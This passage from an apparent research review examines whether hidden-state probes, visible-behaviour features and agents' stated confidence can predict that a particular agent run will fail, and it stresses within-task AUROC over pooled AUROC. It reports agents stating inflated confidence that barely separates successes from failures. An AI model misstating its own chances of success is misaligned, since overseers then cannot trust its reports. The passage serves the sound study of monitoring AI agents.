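The same calculation works for any number of tasks. Let F be the total number of failed runs and S the total number of successful ones, and let F_t and S_t be the numbers for task t. There are F × S pairs in all, and the share that come from the same task is

w = Σ F_t S_t / (F × S)

Because the AUROC is an average over pairs, it is also the weighted average of the AUROC for same-task pairs and the AUROC for pairs from different tasks:

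pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × between-task AUROC

In the Django example, w is (9 + 9)/100 = 0.18. The between-task AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.988, and 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 gives 0.90 again.

With more tasks, w shrinks quickly. Suppose the agent attempts 50 tasks like django-10914 and 50 like django-10973, ten times each. The 500 failed and 500 successful runs make 250,000 pairs, but only 900 of these match two runs of the same task, so w falls from 0.18 to 0.0036. The run-blind predictor still has an AUROC of 0.90. A probe that ranked the between-task pairs equally well and every same-task pair correctly would have a pooled AUROC of only 0.902. In the Laguna-XS.2 coding runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, w is about 0.0007. If the between-task AUROC stayed the same, raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1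 would add less than 0.0004 to the pooled AUROC.

If the agent attempts each task only once, each task has either one failure or one success. Every product F_t S_t is then zero, and so is w. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that a pooled AUROC from such data, however high, cannot by itself show that a predictor detects anything about the individual attempt.

Difficulty alone can also produce AUROCs as high as many of the published ones. Suppose an agent attempts a very large number of tasks, its failure rates on them are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a predictor gives each run the exact failure rate p of its task. Failed runs come more often from hard tasks, so their failure rates have density 2p, while those of successful runs have density 2(1 − p). The chance that a successful run comes from a task with a failure rate below p is 2p − p². The AUROC is therefore

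∫₀¹ 2p(2p − p²) dp = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

Ruan and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.86 after the first step in TextCraft. Their probes may detect more than task difficulty, but detecting difficulty alone could produce AUROCs that high. If the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails the others, the run-blind AUROC is even closer to 1.

### Why testing on new tasks does not remove difficulty

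Splitting the data by task prevents a probe from memorising that the agent usually fails django-10973, but the probe can still learn what hard tasks have in common and use that to identify a new task as hard. The test set still consists almost entirely of pairs from different tasks, so the split does not increase w.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted the difficulty of coding tasks without any data from runs of those tasks. They assumed that an agent's chance of success depends on its ability θ and the task's difficulty β:

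P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

They first estimated both quantities from the results of many agents on the training tasks. Then they fitted a linear model that predicts β from a description of the task, including a language model's ratings of features such as how much specialist knowledge the task requires. On unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks, the predicted chances of success had an AUROC of 0.841. Some of the ratings used the reference solution and the tests, which an agent does not normally see. With ratings based only on the problem statement, the AUROC was 0.786.

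Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues note that an AUROC of 0.841 is similar to those of systems that monitor whole runs. The comparison is not quite fair, because Ge and colleagues pooled the results of strong and weak agents. A baseline that used only each agent's average success rate reached 0.718. For a single agent, that baseline would give every run the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) examined this second source of inflated AUROCs on 17 agent benchmarks. Treating all tasks as equally difficult still gave an AUROC of 0.715, because successful runs came more often from stronger agents. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised this to 0.806, although this predictor cannot distinguish two tasks from the same benchmark. Ruan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model and environment,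 so differences between agents or benchmarks can't explain their results, but differences between tasks within an environment still can.

Krsteski and Meyer therefore also measured how well a predictor ranked the tasks within a benchmark. The best predictor combined features of the task description with measures of how uncertain several language models were when reading a piece of reasoning about the task. Its rank correlation with measured difficulty (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation) was 0.399 on new tasks from the training benchmarks and 0.225 on benchmarks left out of training. These methods therefore predict difficulty only moderately well, and they do not use the hidden states of the agent that will attempt the task.

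### Difficulty in the hidden states before the first token

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* tests probes on a model's hidden states at the end of the prompt, which are the same for every attempt at a question. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.91 whether Qwen2.5-Coder-3B would solve a problem in at least one of five attempts. A simple classifier based on the words in the problem reached 0.86. On maths problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe reached 0.84 and the classifier 0.64. The probes' AUROCs are as high as many of those for probes on agents, although these probes made their predictions before any attempt began.

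The paper also distinguishes what is hard for people from what is hard for the model. For problems from a school mathematics competition, human difficulty estimates were based on students' results. Probes predicted these estimates with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the models' own success rates less well, at 0.40 to 0.64. Probes trained on a model's own success still predicted that model's failures better than the human estimates did. So the probes could detect which problems were hard for that model, and a control that uses only human difficulty ratings may not remove all of this information.

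More reasoning made success harder to predict from the prompt. When GPT-OSS-20B moved from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting, its success rate on maths problems rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The word-based classifier's AUROC also fell, from 0.68 to 0.58, which suggests that the remaining failures depended less on the question. But a small neural network trained on the same hidden states reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so they probably still contained some information about success in a form that a linear probe could not use.

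Other studies have found similar signals with different methods. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other knowledge datasets. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* notes that this approach worked less well on grade-school maths, with an AUROC of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), the probe's score remained correlated with difficulty after the researchers controlled for topic and prompt length, so neither can fully explain the signal.

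A difficulty estimate can help decide how to attempt a task, even though it contains no information about a particular run. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026) estimates the probability that a problem is hard before the model samples any answers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* uses its probes to choose among five options, ranging from a small maths model to GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting. On the MATH problems, this matched the 92% accuracy of the best option at 70% lower cost. A difficulty estimate doesn't help decide whether to stop one run of django-10973 and start another, because the difficulty is the same for both runs.

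### Bulut's tests on reasoning traces

Bulut asked whether the beginning of a written solution reveals anything about its outcome that the problem does not. This is similar to the question about agents, but the models solved maths problems by reasoning in text, without tools.

The first test compared two predictors of whether a model would eventually solve a problem. The baseline used the problem's difficulty level and topic, five simple statistics of its text, and which model attempted it. The second predictor added 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens of the solution, such as the uncertainty of each next-token prediction and how much the hidden state changed from one token to the next. Bulut fixed the method and the criterion for success in advance and evaluated the predictors on the test problems only once.

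The extra measurements raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 (95% confidence interval −0.054 to 0.167) that could easily be due to chance. The test covered only 33 solutions to 17 problems, written by two small models. For Gemma-4 E4B, the baseline already ranked all 16 solutions perfectly, so the extra measurements could not improve it. For Ministral-3 3B, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.76 on 17 solutions. The test found no reliable early signal, but it was too small to rule out a moderately useful one.

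Bulut then tested how well difficulty alone predicts failure on a much larger public dataset of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 maths problems. The predictor scored each solution by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, without using the text of the problem or the solution. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score depended only on whether that attempt had succeeded. The predictor still reached an AUROC of 0.873, which is within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 for published hidden-state probes in the studies Bulut cites. The same method reached 0.917 on a set of graduate-level science questions with 256 attempts each by Llama-3.3-70B, so the effect is not limited to mathematics.

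Leaving out the run being scored keeps its outcome from influencing its own score, but it distorts comparisons within a task. In the Django example, django-10914 has one failed run and nine successful ones. The failed run gets a failure score of 0, because the other nine all succeeded. Each successful run gets 1/9, because one of the other nine failed. The failed run always has the lower score, and the same happens in django-10973. The within-task AUROC is therefore 0 by construction, but the right reference value for a predictor with no information about the run is still 0.5.

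### The rebuilt early probe

The most direct evidence comes from Bulut's reconstruction of a probe that Joey David published in 2025. David's probe predicted whether a solution would be correct from its first four tokens, with an AUROC of 0.84. His data had one solution per problem, so w was zero. Bulut used a public collection with 256 solutions to each of 128 maths problems, all written by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and recovered the hidden states by replaying the solutions.

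With eight solutions per problem, the rebuilt probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, almost the same as David's result. Bulut then tested the probe within problems, using all 256 solutions to each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. Its AUROC there was 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it was also indistinguishable from chance at the other nine points tested, up to 512 tokens into the solution. These 22 problems account for 94% of the failures in the collection.

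The pooled AUROC fell quickly, to 0.586 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 from 32 tokens on. Bulut attributes this to the first few hidden states still reflecting the problem, while the hidden state at the latest token reflects it less as the model writes. This may not apply to a probe that reads the hidden state at the end of an agent's action, which may reflect more of the task than one at an arbitrary point in a solution.

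A probe trained on solutions to many problems may learn mostly about difficulty and miss a weaker signal about the individual attempt. Bulut therefore trained another probe after subtracting each problem's average hidden state, which removes anything identical in all attempts at that problem. The corrected probe was at chance after four tokens, reached an AUROC of 0.556 after 32, and later scored between 0.52 and 0.54. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses the same correction for diffusion language models, which do not write strictly one token after another, and likewise compares only attempts at the same problem.

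Separate probes for each of the 22 problems showed that the early signal was concentrated in three of them, where the AUROC after four tokens was between 0.78 and 0.92. With shuffled labels, the highest AUROC among the 22 problems never exceeded 0.76, so at least the higher values are unlikely to be luck. In two of the three problems, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning first. The three problems contain only 84 of the 2,178 failures. Bulut ran both checks after seeing the main results, so they are more tentative.

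Agents may behave differently because they receive search results and error messages that can differ between runs of the same task, while a model solving a maths problem gets no new information after the prompt. Bulut's models were also small, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, and ran in compressed 4-bit versions.

### A signal between answers to the same question

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found clearer evidence that hidden states contain information about the individual attempt. The model, Ouro-RLTT, passes each token through the same stack of layers four times. Its task was to decide whether a statement followed from a few facts and rules. Kirin trained a probe on the hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point.

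In the first test, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. A baseline using only the prompt's length and the number of reasoning steps the proof required reached 0.686. On a second set of 1,164 questions, a baseline using token probabilities and six facts about the question reached 0.681, almost the same as the probe's 0.683. Combining this baseline with the probe gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline alone, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

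Kirin also compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The probe ranked 74% of the 73 pairs correctly (interval 64% to 83%), so difficulty cannot explain all of its success. A classifier that used only the words in the same text ranked 75% correctly. In most pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion first. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others, so it may mainly have detected that the model was about to answer too soon.

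The within-question result did not clearly extend beyond this model and task. The probe ranked 53% of the pairs correctly on grade-school maths problems and 57% on another version of the same model. Both intervals include 50%, the rate expected by chance.

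## What repeated runs of the same task show

To test whether a probe detects that a particular run is failing, researchers need both successful and failed runs of the same task by the same agent. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues gathered such runs from public datasets and checked how well different predictors separate the failures from the successes. This appears to be the only published test of probes on an agent's hidden states that compares runs of the same task.

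### The runs

| Source | Models | Runs | Tasks | Combinations of task and model with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 3 Llama-3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 926 |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1,741 |
| LiveClawBench (assistant tasks in ten domains) | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 500 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 203 |
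| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 | 174 |

Within-task AUROC uses only the combinations in the last column, because a task that a model always solves or always fails has no successful and failed runs to compare with each other. The number of these combinations depends partly on how many times the model attempts each task. If a model fails a task 10% of the time, the probability of seeing both outcomes is 27% in three attempts and about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 0.1¹⁰) in ten.

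The average over tasks weights each task by its number of pairs, where a pair is one failed run and one successful run of that task. With ten attempts, a task with five failures has 25 pairs and a task with one failure has nine, so tasks that the agent solves about half the time count most.

### How well a predictor does without seeing the run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues first scored each run by the failure rate of the same model's other runs on that task. This run-blind predictor had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 on the SWE-agent data and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. Its within-task AUROC is 0.500, as it is for any run-blind predictor.

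This predictor needs earlier runs of the task, which a developer often won't have. A version that used only the text of the problem and the name of the software repository reached 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. On LiveClawBench, a predictor that used only the difficulty level and domain assigned to each task by the benchmark's creators reached 0.826, which was 0.134 higher than one trained on the agent's visible behaviour. How easily a predictor can detect difficulty in advance therefore varies a lot between benchmarks.

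The LiveClawBench data also show that the current run can add little to the pooled AUROC obtained from the model's other runs of the same task. The failure rate in those other runs gave an AUROC of 0.894, the visible behaviour in the whole current run gave 0.726, and the two together gave 0.923.

Task difficulty has a similar effect outside coding. On tau2-bench, where agents use tools to handle customer-service requests, the failure rate in a task's other runs predicted a run's outcome with a pooled AUROC of 0.752 to 0.901 (median 0.855) across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent set-up.

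### Probes on replayed coding runs

For the hidden-state test, the researchers replayed the SWE-bench Verified runs that Silva and colleagues had published. After steps 1, 3, 5 and 10, they took the hidden states at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40 for the last token the agent had written. They trained a separate linear probe for each combination of step and layer.

The within-task AUROC averaged 0.509 for Qwen3.6 and 0.513 for Laguna. Only one probe, for Qwen3.6 with an AUROC of 0.551, differed significantly from chance after correction for multiple tests. The repository and the length of the run could be predicted almost perfectly from the same hidden states, so the replay had recovered detailed information about the task and the agent's progress. But the probes could not use that information to predict which of two runs of the same task would fail.

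The baseline using only text position and step count beat the best Laguna probe in pooled AUROC by 0.071 after one step, 0.093 after three, 0.055 after five and 0.029 after ten. Among runs of the same task, its AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503, close to chance. All runs have the same step count at a given checkpoint, so only text position could help the baseline. After one step, text position probably reflects little more than the length of the task description.

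The relation between run length and failure also depends on which runs are compared. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) covers 9,374 coding runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. According to a summary by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, failed runs were longer than successful runs by the same agent, but often shorter than successful runs by other agents on the same task.

### What the result rules out

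A within-task AUROC close to 0.5 could mean that the probe detects nothing or that the test was too small to find a weak signal. For Laguna, the standard error was 0.0193. A test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.054. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not one of 0.53, although such a test would still miss an AUROC of 0.554 one time in five.

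A simple model gives an idea of how small these effects are. Suppose that the runs of a task fall into two equal groups after the first few steps. Runs in one group fail with probability p, which is above one half, and runs in the other with probability 1 − p. A predictor that always identifies the group ranks a failed and a successful run correctly with probability p² and gives them the same score with probability 2p(1 − p). Its AUROC is

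p² + p(1 − p) = p

An AUROC of 0.554 would then mean failure rates of 55.4% and 44.6%. A poor first step might raise the chance of failure from 40% to 60%, which most developers would want to know about. Even a probe that identified poor first steps perfectly would then have an AUROC of only 0.60, because the outcome also depends on what happens later. A low AUROC early in a run may therefore reflect how much of the outcome is still undecided, as well as any weakness in the probe.

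The limit of 0.554 applies to the average over tasks, so a few tasks could still have a strong signal. If the AUROC were 0.8 for tasks with a tenth of the pairs and 0.5 for the rest, the average would be 0.53. Bulut found that three maths problems with few failures accounted for most of the early signal. Tasks with few failures have few pairs, so a similar signal in the coding runs would hardly affect the average.

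### How far the null result reaches

The result covers two medium-sized open models, and the researchers calculated the limit of 0.554 only for Laguna. The result also depends on the kind of probe. Each probe reads one token and can only compute a weighted sum, so it would miss information spread over several steps or information that needs a more flexible classifier.

The probes' training data may matter more. It came from runs of many tasks, where differences in difficulty explain most of the outcomes, so the probes could predict well without detecting a weaker difference between runs of the same task. For the SWE-agent data, the researchers also trained a predictor directly on same-task comparisons of visible behaviour. Its within-task AUROC was 0.526 after one step, 0.535 after three and 0.547 after five, a modest improvement. They report no such training for hidden states, although they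 could have done it, for example, by subtracting each problem's average hidden state, as Bulut does.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, show how much training can change what a probe detects. They compared two kinds of wrong solutions to maths problems by two Qwen3 models: those in which a single step had put the correct answer out of reach, and those in which the model could still have reached it from every point tested. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on final outcomes gave the first kind a higher predicted chance of being correct in 76% of pairs. A probe trained partly on how often the model recovered did so in only 40%. Both probes used hidden states from the same layers, but they differed in several other ways.

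The coding probes also seem to have been weak in general. For Laguna, the pooled AUROC was only about 0.62, which was 0.107 higher than the within-task AUROC. The probes therefore detected difficulty poorly too, whereas a probe in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* predicted a small model's success on maths problems from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.84. Difficulty may be harder to detect in a large software project, or the probes may have extracted only part of what the hidden states contain.

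Another limitation is that the replay excluded runs longer than 16,000 tokens. The median run in Silva and colleagues' full collection had about 36,000 tokens, but that figure includes the harder SWE-bench Pro tasks, which the replay did not use. For Laguna, the exclusion reduced the number of tasks with both successful and failed runs from 203 to 142. For Qwen3.6, all 174 such tasks remained, which is surprising if the same cutoff removed many of its runs.

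A failing agent may be easiest to recognise in the excluded runs, for example because it keeps trying the same fix. We can infer little about those runs from this result. On the other hand, step 10 comes relatively late in a short run, which should have made prediction easier. Laguna's median run on these tasks had 55 steps, so step 10 comes less than a fifth of the way through.

### Later steps and weaker models

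Predictors that use visible behaviour do find differences between runs of the same task, but mostly later. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained one on features such as message lengths, error words, repeated actions and the range of tools used. These are its results on the SWE-agent data:

| Steps seen | Runs | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
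| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The increase also appears when the set of runs is held fixed. Among the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten steps, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one step to 0.598 after ten.

A likely reason is that many runs have not yet gone wrong in the first few steps. Subhnil and colleagues tested this for maths by restarting the model from many points in each wrong solution and counting how often it still reached the correct answer. When a solution was lost at a single step, that step usually came late. Before that step, a monitor can only estimate the risk of a mistake. The same may be true of coding agents, particularly since they can undo an edit, but nobody seems to have run this test on them.

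The signal did not grow on SWE-rebench, where the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from step 2 to step 20, even with 67,074 runs. The choice of features does not seem to explain the contrast with SWE-agent, because using the SWE-rebench features on the SWE-agent runs changed the AUROC by at most 0.035. However, the agents also differed. Qwen3-Coder-480B succeeded in about 48% of the SWE-rebench runs, while the Llama-3 models succeeded in about 17% of the SWE-agent runs, though the tasks were different.

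Stronger models seem to fail less predictably. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, the correlation between a model's capability and the within-task AUROC was −0.66. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. In the SWE-agent data, it was 0.636 for Llama-8B after ten steps and 0.569 for Llama-405B. Perhaps weaker agents more often fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a command that does not work, while stronger ones more often produce a plausible but wrong solution. The researchers treat the relation between capability and AUROC as an association, since the models also differ in other ways.

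The figures for single models are imprecise. LiveClawBench has three attempts per task and model, so each combination with both outcomes provides two pairs, and each model has about 59 pairs on average. With so few pairs, random guessing would often score 0.08 above or below 0.5. The values for the two strongest models are therefore compatible with chance, and the 0.832 could be quite far from the true value.

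The effects of depth and capability were both measured from visible behaviour. The hidden-state probes covered only the first ten steps of runs by two models, too narrow a range to show whether either effect applies to the probes. In those coding runs, a predictor using visible behaviour was near chance at the same early steps and reached a within-task AUROC of only 0.656 when it was given the whole run.

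Tests on single answers, where the model uses no tools, suggest that hidden states contain some information of this kind. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) sampled ten answers to each question and compared right and wrong answers to the same question. Its probe had a within-question AUROC of 0.650 in one set of about 1,000 questions and 0.637 in another. Counting how many of the ten samples gave the same answer worked about as well, with AUROCs of 0.637 and 0.669. In the larger of Kirin's comparisons, with 237 pairs of answers, the probe ranked 71% of pairs correctly and a classifier that used only the words ranked 76% correctly.

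Token probabilities also rank answers to different questions more accurately than answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested several measures of certainty in models' reasoning. One ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly when the two answers were to different questions, but only 58.3% when they were to the same question. The ranking was more accurate for different questions in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure.

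### Why probes did so much better in games and shopping

These results seem to conflict with those of Ruan and colleagues, whose probes reached AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.86 after one step in TextCraft and 0.896 after three steps in WebShop. Those AUROCs are pooled, which explains part of the difference, but the Laguna probes reached only about 0.62 on the same measure.

The tasks could account for much of that difference. A probe might detect a long chain of TextCraft recipes more easily than the difficulty of repairing a large software project. The TextCraft probes could then have a much higher pooled AUROC without being any better at comparing runs of the same task. Simple difficulty predictors varied in success by a similar amount between LiveClawBench and the coding data.

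The runs also differ in length, so one step can be half of a short game but only a fiftieth of a coding run. A wrong purchase ends a WebShop run at once, while a coding agent can test its work and try again. The increase in WebShop between the first and third steps fits the pattern in the SWE-agent data, where differences between runs became easier to detect as the work progressed. Of the results in games and shopping, this increase is the best candidate for a signal about the individual run.

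The agents in TextCraft and WebShop had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and the LiveClawBench results suggest that weaker agents fail more predictably. Weakness probably makes these agents' failures easier to predict, but it can hardly explain an AUROC of 0.86 after one step. The Llama-3 models in the SWE-agent data failed 83% of their runs, but their within-task AUROC after one step was only 0.509.

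Differences between the probes seem less important. Both groups used linear probes on the last token of the agent's output. Ruan and colleagues standardised the hidden states, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did not. This can change the effect of the penalty on large weights, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues chose the strength of that penalty separately for each probe.

A within-task AUROC for the TextCraft and WebShop runs would largely settle whether the probes detect something about the individual run or only the difficulty of the task. Suppose 40 of the 100 TextCraft tasks had four failed and four successful runs each. By the formula that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use, a probe with no information about the individual run would then score between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of cases. If the real probes scored 0.7 or more, they would clearly be detecting something about the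 run, while a score near 0.5 would mean that their early success came almost entirely from task difficulty.

A simpler check is whether most runs of a TextCraft task open with exactly the same text. If they do, the step-1 probe must give those runs the same score, so its AUROC of 0.86 must come mainly from differences between tasks.

If the probes passed the within-task test, researchers would still need to find out whether the difference came from the tasks or the models. They could run the small models on coding tasks and the larger ones in TextCraft, repeating each task and probing at comparable points in each run. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) plans to make a related distinction for coding agents, using separate alarms for a hard problem, a weak model and a bad run, so that a developer knows whether to stop, switch models or try again.

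## Probes compared with the agent's stated confidence

A developer can estimate whether a run will fail by asking the agent how likely it is to succeed. The answer is called the agent's verbalized, or stated, confidence. Any model can give one, whereas a probe needs access to hidden states. Some providers also supply the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, which can serve as another estimate. A probe is worth using only if it predicts failure earlier or more accurately than these simpler methods.

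### One search scored in three ways

In the boots run, the agent first searched for "waterproof boots women 8". Suppose the developer wants an estimate of its chance of success right after this search. The numbers in this example are invented.

The agent could state its confidence, say 85%, along with the search. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents give a confidence from 0 to 100 with every tool call. For one model, they also asked for it in a separate call after each step, and the results followed the same pattern.

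Token probabilities take a little calculation. If the model gave the four words of the search probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.95 (counting each word as one token), the average is 0.85. Many researchers use perplexity instead:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of token i and n is the number of tokens. Perplexity is 1 when the model is certain of every token, and here it is about 1.20. Both measures reflect how strongly the model expected the words it wrote. Neither refers to the task, so a search that leaves out "hiking" can still look confident.

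The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the search. In the earlier worked example, it gave the run a failure score of 0.88, which means a 12% chance of success.

Developers can recalibrate stated confidence and token probabilities using the outcomes of earlier runs. A common method is Platt scaling, the rising curve that Mammen and colleagues apply to their probe. It turns a probability p into

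p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·ln(p/(1 − p)) + c)))

with a and c chosen to fit the known outcomes. If a is 0.5 and c is −1.2, a stated confidence of 85% becomes about 42%. The average token probability needs its own values of a and c, because 0.85 means something different there.

Platt scaling cannot separate two runs with the same stated confidence. If the agent also states 85% in the run where it includes "hiking", Platt scaling changes both runs' confidence to 42%, whereas the probe gave the "hiking" run a failure score of only 0.28.

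### How well stated confidence predicts success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected estimates of success before, during and after 100 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent, built on the same model as the agent doing the work, made the estimates. It could read files but not run code. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the code repository. During the work it judged the steps so far, and afterwards it judged the finished patch.

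| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | Three-quarters through | After | AUROC before | Three-quarters through | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high before and after the work, and they barely separated successes from failures. The AUROCs are imprecise because there were few successes. For GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates before the work, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

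Agents' stated confidence usually fell as they worked, but the drop did not indicate failure. For Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell by an average of 46 percentage points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones.

Seeing the finished patch did not clearly improve the estimates either. Estimates made before the work can only reflect the difficulty of the task, and estimates made after seeing the patch had no higher AUROC on average. There is therefore no sign that seeing the patch helped the agent detect what went wrong in a particular run. On one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an option in another program. The second agent raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible patch, but the patch failed.

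Kaddour and colleagues also told the second agent to look for bugs before estimating. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates about equally for good and bad patches. Platt scaling of that model's ordinary estimates gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But the ordinary estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58, so the rescaled values probably lie mostly near the 35% success rate and would hardly help a developer choose which patches to check.

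Agents that search the web for answers were much better at judging their finished work. Li and colleagues tested five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on three sets of difficult research questions, with eight runs per question. The confidence that agents stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, while measures based on token probabilities averaged about 0.66 to 0.70. Stated confidence beat every one of those measures in all 15 combinations of model and question set.

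Halfway through the runs, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, all were below 0.70. Training a classifier on five measures together did not improve early prediction. The agents' average stated confidence at the halfway point was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. If agents had been less confident on the questions they usually fail, that alone would have raised the early AUROC, so their early confidence apparently depended little even on how hard the question was.

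Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to agents changing direction. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its stated confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of the clues, so a monitor would have wrongly flagged the run at step 4. The agent then opened a page about Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer, and its confidence rose to 85% and finally 95%.

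Such changes of direction occurred in 87% of the runs on BrowseComp, one of the question sets. The correlation between stated confidence and success was below 0.15 before the last change in a run and 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. This fits the explanation, but steps after the last change are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence anyway.

Stated confidence was more useful midway through command-line tasks. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 such tasks, its AUROC for three models was 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that agents change direction less often on these tasks because their commands alter files and limit what they can do next. The agents also see the output of their commands, while the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study could not run the code, which may explain part of the gap between the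 two sets of coding results.

### How a model arrives at a stated confidence

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might have already evaluated its answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. They gave the model a question with its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence. The hidden state at the line break cannot reflect the request, because the request comes later.

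The researchers computed a direction in the hidden states that separates high-confidence cases from low-confidence ones. Adding this direction at the line break changed the rating the model gave later, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Adding it at the colon just before the rating had the strongest effect in layers 30 to 35. Adding it at the token immediately after the line break had no effect.

They then transplanted the hidden state at the line break from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence case lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between cases with similar confidence did not shift the rating in this way, so the state must carry information about confidence as well as the answer.

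The researchers also blocked the model from using particular earlier tokens when it produced the rating. Blocking the line break changed the rating in up to 21% of cases. Blocking the question and the answer changed it in about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. The model therefore seems to evaluate its answer right after writing it and retrieve that evaluation when asked for a rating. Blocking tokens only partly disrupted the rating, so other routes probably contribute.

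This evaluation reflects more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. But stated confidence predicted correctness no better than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did (AUROC 0.71 compared with 0.75).

A probe may detect information that never affects the agent's stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues could predict correctness from hidden states at many positions, including some where their interventions did not change the model's confidence rating. Their experiments cover answers to single questions, so it is unclear whether an agent forms a similar evaluation after each action.

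### Where a probe gives better probabilities

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared a probe with stated confidence in a model trained to forecast events from news articles. The two methods ranked the forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence. The probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. The model was right 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%.

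This comparison favours the probe because the researchers had fitted its scores to the outcomes of similar forecasts but left the agent's stated confidence unadjusted. Recalibrating the stated confidence might have removed much of the difference.

The same researchers made a fairer comparison on competition maths, using a version of Qwen3-8B they had trained to state well-calibrated confidence. After recalibration, stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 compared with 0.143). The probe was still better at ranking the answers, with an AUROC of 0.929 compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, which was based on token probabilities.

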